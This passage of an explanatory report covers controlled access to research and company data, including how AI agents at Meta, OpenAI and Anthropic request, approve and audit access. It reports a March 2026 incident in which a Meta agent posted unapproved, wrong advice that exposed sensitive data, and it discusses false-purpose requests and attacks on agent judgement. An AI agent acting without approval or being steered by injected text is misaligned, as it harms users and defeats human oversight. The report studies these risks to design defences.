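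The company can also release the data in stages. Omar might start with Clio's summaries, then read 500 refusals from the groups that look strange, and receive the other 4,500 only if the first 500 don't answer his question. The data owner can review his work from each stage before she releases more. Someone using the project as cover would have to do a good part of it before receiving all the data.

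### NIH's reforms

After discovering the misuse of children's data, NIH began sharing data from the ABCD Study through a new platform with a stricter application process. Researchers must now take training in responsible data use, belong to an approved institution and have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct, according to the ABCD Study.

These rules would probably not have stopped Pesta's first request, since he could have taken the training and then applied. The rule on past misuse is more useful because it stops a person NIH has caught from getting access again, unless a colleague applies on their behalf.

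In December, NIH (2025) published a draft policy for a broader reform, which is not yet final. It proposes that NIH-funded research should keep 11 types of human data under controlled access, including genetic data, personal health data, precise locations and images of the face or head. Researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or international agreement allowed it.

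Under the draft policy, a repository would have to review requests before granting access, confirm who the applicants are, restrict sharing with certain countries and meet a security standard. Requiring people to register and showing them non-binding guidance would not be enough.

NIH took comments until 18 March 2026 and published 142 submissions in its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*. The first two object to the security standard. Lucina Uddin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that scientists with fewer resources can't easily meet it, so it effectively prevents them from sharing data. Susan Tapert of the University of California, San Diego, who helps lead the ABCD Study, supports protecting participants but says the standard was written for sensitive government information and is too burdensome for data that no longer identifies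 anyone.

Their objection is strongest for small institutions, which have few researchers to share the cost of a secure system. Tapert's point about data without names is weaker, since Pesta's group misused that kind of data from her study. But a security standard would have done little to prevent that misuse, because it protects data from intruders and careless handling and doesn't test whether an approved researcher is doing the approved research.

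The policy still appears to be a draft. NIH cites GAO's recommendation that it actively monitor whether researchers follow its data management and security rules. Yet the draft's four minimum requirements for repositories don't include comparing what a researcher did with what they proposed. An applicant with a real university post and a secure computer could satisfy all four while giving a false purpose.

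## What changes when AI agents request, approve and use data?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, choosing which tables to search and which queries to run. An agent given Nadia's question about anxious users could search the company's whole catalogue, try dozens of tables and write up an answer during her lunch break. Agents strain both regimes because open sharing has relied partly on people not knowing where to look, and an authorisation workflow relies on people making few enough requests for someone to read each one.

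OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and GitHub have built agents that answer staff questions about company data. GitHub's agent is available to every employee, according to the company's *How we built an internal data analytics agent*. Most of what these companies have published about such agents concerns business figures, such as sign-ups and revenue. They have said much less about agents that work with user conversations or safety-testing records, where a mistake could do more harm.

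### Reaching everything a person can open

Finding the right table among OpenAI's 70,000 datasets could take a data scientist hours, according to VentureBeat. The company's agent now answers many questions in minutes. Slow searches wasted time, but they also gave some accidental protection, because an employee who kept access from an earlier job might never have come across the tables she could still open. An agent may find them while looking for something else, so over-entitlement becomes more dangerous even if nobody grants new permissions.

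Agents also combine data from different teams. Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that a senior leader can draw on sales data, engineering metrics and product analytics in one query. Each owner may have had good reason to share their own table, but none of them decided whether people should see all three together. Meta describes the same change in its data warehouse, where people used to find data through teammates and owners could simply approve members of closely related teams.

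At Meta, queries by agents grew 30-fold in six months, according to ZenML's *Agentic Transformation of Enterprise Data Analytics at Scale* (2026), a summary of a talk by a Meta engineering director. Some of that growth may come from agents running several queries to answer one question, but auditors still have more log entries to check.

More people are using the data. Meta (2026) reports that 77% of its data scientists and data engineers use its analytics agent every week, along with about five times as many people in other roles. Many of these people presumably have good uses for data that they couldn't have analysed themselves. But a salesperson who would never have known a dataset existed can now find it by asking a question in plain English.

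On a given day, 88% of queries by Meta's data scientists use only tables that the same person has queried in the previous 90 days. This is encouraging for data owners who want to limit access, because if Meta removed each data scientist's access to tables they hadn't used for 90 days, at least 88% of queries would still run. The other 12% would include much of the exploratory work, so Meta would need a quick way to approve those.

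Meta's agent uses each employee's past queries to identify the tables relevant to their work, and staff can have it use a colleague's query history to draw on that person's expertise. This spreads knowledge that only one analyst used to have. But a query can contain a user's name or the codename of a secret project, so a company that shares query histories also has to protect them.

### Whose permissions does the agent use?

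OpenAI's data agent uses the permissions of whoever is asking. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) explains that staff can query only tables they could already open. If someone lacks access, the agent tells them or looks for another dataset they are allowed to use. It can write only to a temporary area that OpenAI regularly wipes. This arrangement is simple, but if a user has more access than they need, the agent does too.

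Anthropic's agent in Slack, the workplace messaging service, has its own account. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, warn that anyone who can message the agent can ask about everything its account can read, whatever their own permissions. Adding the agent to a channel therefore gives every member access to that data. Only the data team may add it, and the team keeps the list of channels.

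Anthropic also limits the shared account to curated tables, without access to raw event records or columns that contain personal data. Claude flags new columns that look personal, a human confirms the label, and the label carries over to any table made from that column. Each query records the conversation it came from and, where Slack supplies it, the person who asked. In effect, Anthropic runs open internal sharing for a restricted selection of its data. Peng and Zhao recommend settling the account's permissions before writing the agent's code, because widening access later is much easier than taking it back.

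Meta starts with the user's permissions when deciding what an agent can access, but marks each action as the agent's. According to *Data Governance in the World of Agents* (Mangtani, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent's identity is passed along with the user's credentials, so the log can record who started the task, which agent acted and which policy allowed it. If a user's agent opened 5,000 conversations in a minute, an ordinary log would show only the user's name.

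A separate identity also lets Meta give an agent much less access than its user has, even if that user is an executive who can open almost anything. Meta's rules can allow an agent's query, return only totals, hide sensitive details or block the query.

### Meta's access agents

In August 2025, Meta described a system in which agents also help decide who gets access. One agent works for the person who wants the data, and another for the data owner.

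The data-user agent has three specialised parts, with a further agent that directs requests among them.

- One part suggests alternatives, such as an unrestricted table, an existing analysis or a version of the query that leaves out restricted columns. Previously, people often had to know the right colleague to learn that these existed.
- A second part lets people explore small amounts of data at low risk before they apply for full access.
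- A third part writes permission requests and negotiates with the data-owner agent.

The data-owner agent has two main parts. The first handles incoming requests "like a junior engineer", following a procedure that the owning team provides. The second proposes and configures access rules for the team, based on what the data means and who has used it. So that a language model can read the warehouse, Meta presents it as text arranged like nested folders containing the tables, policies and written procedures. The agents get a read-only summary of it.

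An employee can state her purpose by taking on a role for her current task, or the system can infer it from her recent activity. If a failed data pipeline wakes an engineer at midnight, the tables she opens next probably relate to the failure. Inferring her purpose saves her from filling in a form during an emergency, but it is still a guess, and an engineer on call could also look up a former partner's data during the incident.

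### One request for a partial preview

Meta's most detailed example is the *partial data preview*, which lets an employee see a small part of a restricted table without getting full access. Suppose Priya, a Meta engineer, is investigating the midnight failure and wants a random sample of rows from a table her team doesn't own.

1. The warehouse blocks her query. The system already knows who she is and which table she tried to open, so she doesn't have to explain either.
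2. The data-user agent gathers her recent code changes, tasks, posts, incident reports, dashboards and documents, along with her job profile. From these and the form of her query, it infers that she is repairing the pipeline.
3. The data-owner agent works out which tables and columns the query would read. It fetches their descriptions and the owning team's procedure.
4. A language model decides whether to allow the query and records its reasons.
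5. A separate program, which follows fixed rules, calculates the risk and checks the decision against it. Meta added this step in case the agents malfunction or someone attacks them.
6. If the query passes, Priya sees the sample. The system keeps the query, the agents' working and the outcome, and the data owner can later review the decision and give feedback.

The system controls access to individual queries rather than whole tables, taking into account whether a query returns totals or a random sample. A random sample is usually safer than a search for a named person. Totals aren't always safe, because the answer to "how many times did this user mention divorce?" is a single number that still reveals something private. A company would also need to set a minimum group size for totals.

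Priya also has a daily data-access budget, which Meta sets according to how much data she typically uses. The budget makes it hard to copy a whole table in one night, whatever reason for access the agents have accepted. It is much less effective against someone who copies slowly. If the budget were 500 records a day, someone could collect 10,000 in 20 working days. Linwei Ding spread his copying at Google over about a year. A second limit on the total taken from any one sensitive table would help. People who normally read a lot of data also get larger budgets, although they are often the ones who could do the most damage.

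When Meta described the system, a person still oversaw full permission requests, but the company expected the agents to become more independent. By June 2026, Mangtani and colleagues were describing a tool that automatically approves requests where policy permits. Without automatic approval, an agent that met a restriction would stop, and its user would have to file a ticket and wait hours or days. They also see faster approval as a security measure, because people avoid the official route when a workaround is faster.

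### How accurate are the decisions?

Meta tests the system every day on past requests, using the applicants' activity, their profiles and the queries they ran. Meta's written account gives no results, but PPC Land's *Meta announces agentic solution for data warehouse security and access* reports that Uday Savagaonkar, a Meta engineer, put the system's overall recall at 90% in the accompanying talk, with 73% for acceptances and 100% for rejections. Recall here appears to mean the share of people's earlier decisions that the agents reproduced, so the agents would have approved 73% of the requests that people had approved and none of those that people had refused.

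A test on old requests can't establish either of PPC Land's conclusions, that 73% of users got immediate access and that data owners' work fell by the same proportion. If the three figures come from one set of requests, only about 37% of that set deserved approval, and the share may be quite different among the requests that owners normally receive. The result suggests that the agents erred towards caution, and that a person would still have to handle about 270 of every 1,000 requests that deserved approval.

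The perfect score on rejections is stronger evidence if the test included many bad requests. An agent that wrongly approves 2% of bad requests would still have a 13% chance of rejecting all of them in a test with 100. A more serious problem is that the test treats the human decision as the right answer. If an owner approved a request because of a lie, an agent that approves it for the same reason is marked correct.

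Later accounts don't fill these gaps. Mangtani and colleagues give a target of cutting interruptions from hours or days to seconds or minutes, but they don't report error rates, how many requests the tool approves by itself, or how often a data owner later disagrees.

### False purposes

An agent can check a stated purpose against far more of the applicant's work than a busy colleague would read. When Omar asks to study refusals, the agent can within seconds look for a team plan, code that analyses refusals and messages about the project. An agent that could read what Bryan Pesta told both NIH and his university might have noticed that the two accounts differed. An agent also has no reason to approve a request just because the applicant is senior or asks in person.

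Applicants can also use agents to write their requests. A detailed, well-argued request used to be evidence that someone had spent time on it. An agent can now write one in seconds, with a plausible sample size and a list of the exact columns needed, whether or not the applicant means to do the study. Approvers should therefore give almost no weight to how well a request is written.

Meta's design makes this problem worse in one respect. The data-user agent and the data-owner agent both read the owning team's procedure, the first to guide applicants and the second to judge them. This guidance saves everyone time by teaching honest applicants what to ask for, but it also helps dishonest applicants meet the owner's criteria.

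Agents can also rewrite and resubmit a request with little effort. If a reviewer catches 80% of false requests and judges each version independently, an applicant who submits ten versions has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. In practice the judgments wouldn't be independent, because the same model tends to object to the same things. Even so, easy resubmission makes it more important to keep refused requests on file.

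The best evidence comes from records that the applicant didn't write. An automatic alert about a failed pipeline is hard for Priya to fake, and she would need her manager's help to fake a task that the manager assigned last month. A planning document that she created yesterday would be easy to fake. The agent can't detect fronting even with good records, because everything it checks would be true.

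Security designers disagree about how much to rely on an agent's judgement. Valente and Zalewski (2026) describe Google's approach, Beyond Zero, which uses fixed rules and AI reasoning to decide whether to allow each action by a person or agent. It is meant to handle thousands of decisions per second. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* acknowledges that such continuous authorisation is still at an early stage across the industry.

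In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues for relying less on judgement, because an attacker who influences the text a system reads can also influence the purpose it infers. Under his model, an agent gets credentials for one task, such as reading three tables for ten minutes, and its access can only shrink while the task runs. For example, once the agent reads protected data, it might lose the ability to send anything outside the company until the task ends.

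Silverlock says the two approaches are complementary. For private datasets, the fixed limits should come first because they still protect users when the reviewer believes a lie, as does releasing less data.

### Summaries and chains of agents

Agents produce many copies of what they read. Their working notes, logs and search indexes can all contain restricted data, often in places that the original access rules don't cover. The abstract of Mangtani's talk *Data Governance in the World of Agents* (2026) lists several ways that controls designed for people fail, including confusion over whose identity an agent is using, a gradual build-up of permissions, and leakage through chains of agents. Such a leak could happen when one agent summarises restricted conversations for a second agent, which puts the summary in a report that the whole company can read.

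Meta's approach is a closed environment called DataVM. The agent sends in a question from outside and gets back a controlled reference to the result, without seeing the raw data. The system creates a new environment for most questions and deletes it afterwards. Before anything leaves, the system checks which data produced the answer, whether any of it is sensitive and whether the person may see it. A query can therefore search widely while releasing very little. DataVM resembles the data clean room that researchers used to study ChatGPT, except that people don't have to approve every query in advance.

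Mangtani and colleagues describe several unsolved problems. Meta is still deciding how to combine the rules that apply when agents with different permissions work together. If a user asks the company to delete her data, traces may remain in *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that let a program search text by meaning. Meta also hasn't finished making each action traceable to a particular agent across all its systems.

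### The March 2026 incident at Meta

An agent can contribute to a data exposure without having access to the data. In March 2026, The Information reported that a Meta engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from a colleague on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and this exposed sensitive company and user data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it.

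The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the exposure lasted almost two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says it lasted over two. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It told reporters that "no user data was mishandled", and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

Futurism reports that Meta also stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself and that the employee knew the advice came from a bot. Both points matter, but neither excuses the agent's unapproved post, which started the chain of events. According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), the employee told The Information that other security problems had made the incident worse.

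Checking stated purposes wouldn't have prevented this, because nobody was applying for data. The employee had enough authority to expose the data by mistake. A company could instead require a second person to approve any change that gives more people access to sensitive data, as it might for edits to training data, or have software block the change until someone confirms it. The second person would need to examine the change itself, since another agent's assurance that it was safe could be wrong too.

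### Agents as investigators

Meta also uses agents to look for misuse after it has happened. In a conference talk, *Autonomous Policy Validation*, Huang (2026) described agents that investigate suspected violations of the company's rules on access to user data. The agents analyse logs together with other records of an employee's work, and either help human investigators or do part of their work. The published abstract gives no figures for how many violations the agents find or how many innocent people they flag.

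AI agents could make audits much more useful. At the Norwegian hospitals, staff opened far more records than anyone could check, and an auditor who found a strange entry still had to work out the reason for it. An agent could collect the relevant task, messages and code for every strange entry and close the cases with an obvious explanation. Open sharing and escalation would benefit most, because they depend on a realistic chance of detecting misuse.

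Most flags would probably be false alarms, as they are when reviewers screen requests, so a person should see the evidence and hear the employee's explanation before the company punishes anyone.

The investigating agent also becomes a sensitive system, because it can read everyone's logs and much of their work. A manager who could question it freely might use it to find out which employee had been talking to the safety team. The company should limit who can give it tasks and record each task in a log that the investigators can't edit.

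If the agents that approve access and the agents that investigate it rely on the same records, one false record can mislead both. Suppose Omar creates a fake project plan, and the reviewing agent accepts it as evidence that he needs the logs. An investigating agent that later finds the same plan will conclude that he had a legitimate reason for access. The investigating agent would do better to check whether he ever produced the table of refusal rates he had promised, and whether the team named in the plan had heard of the project.
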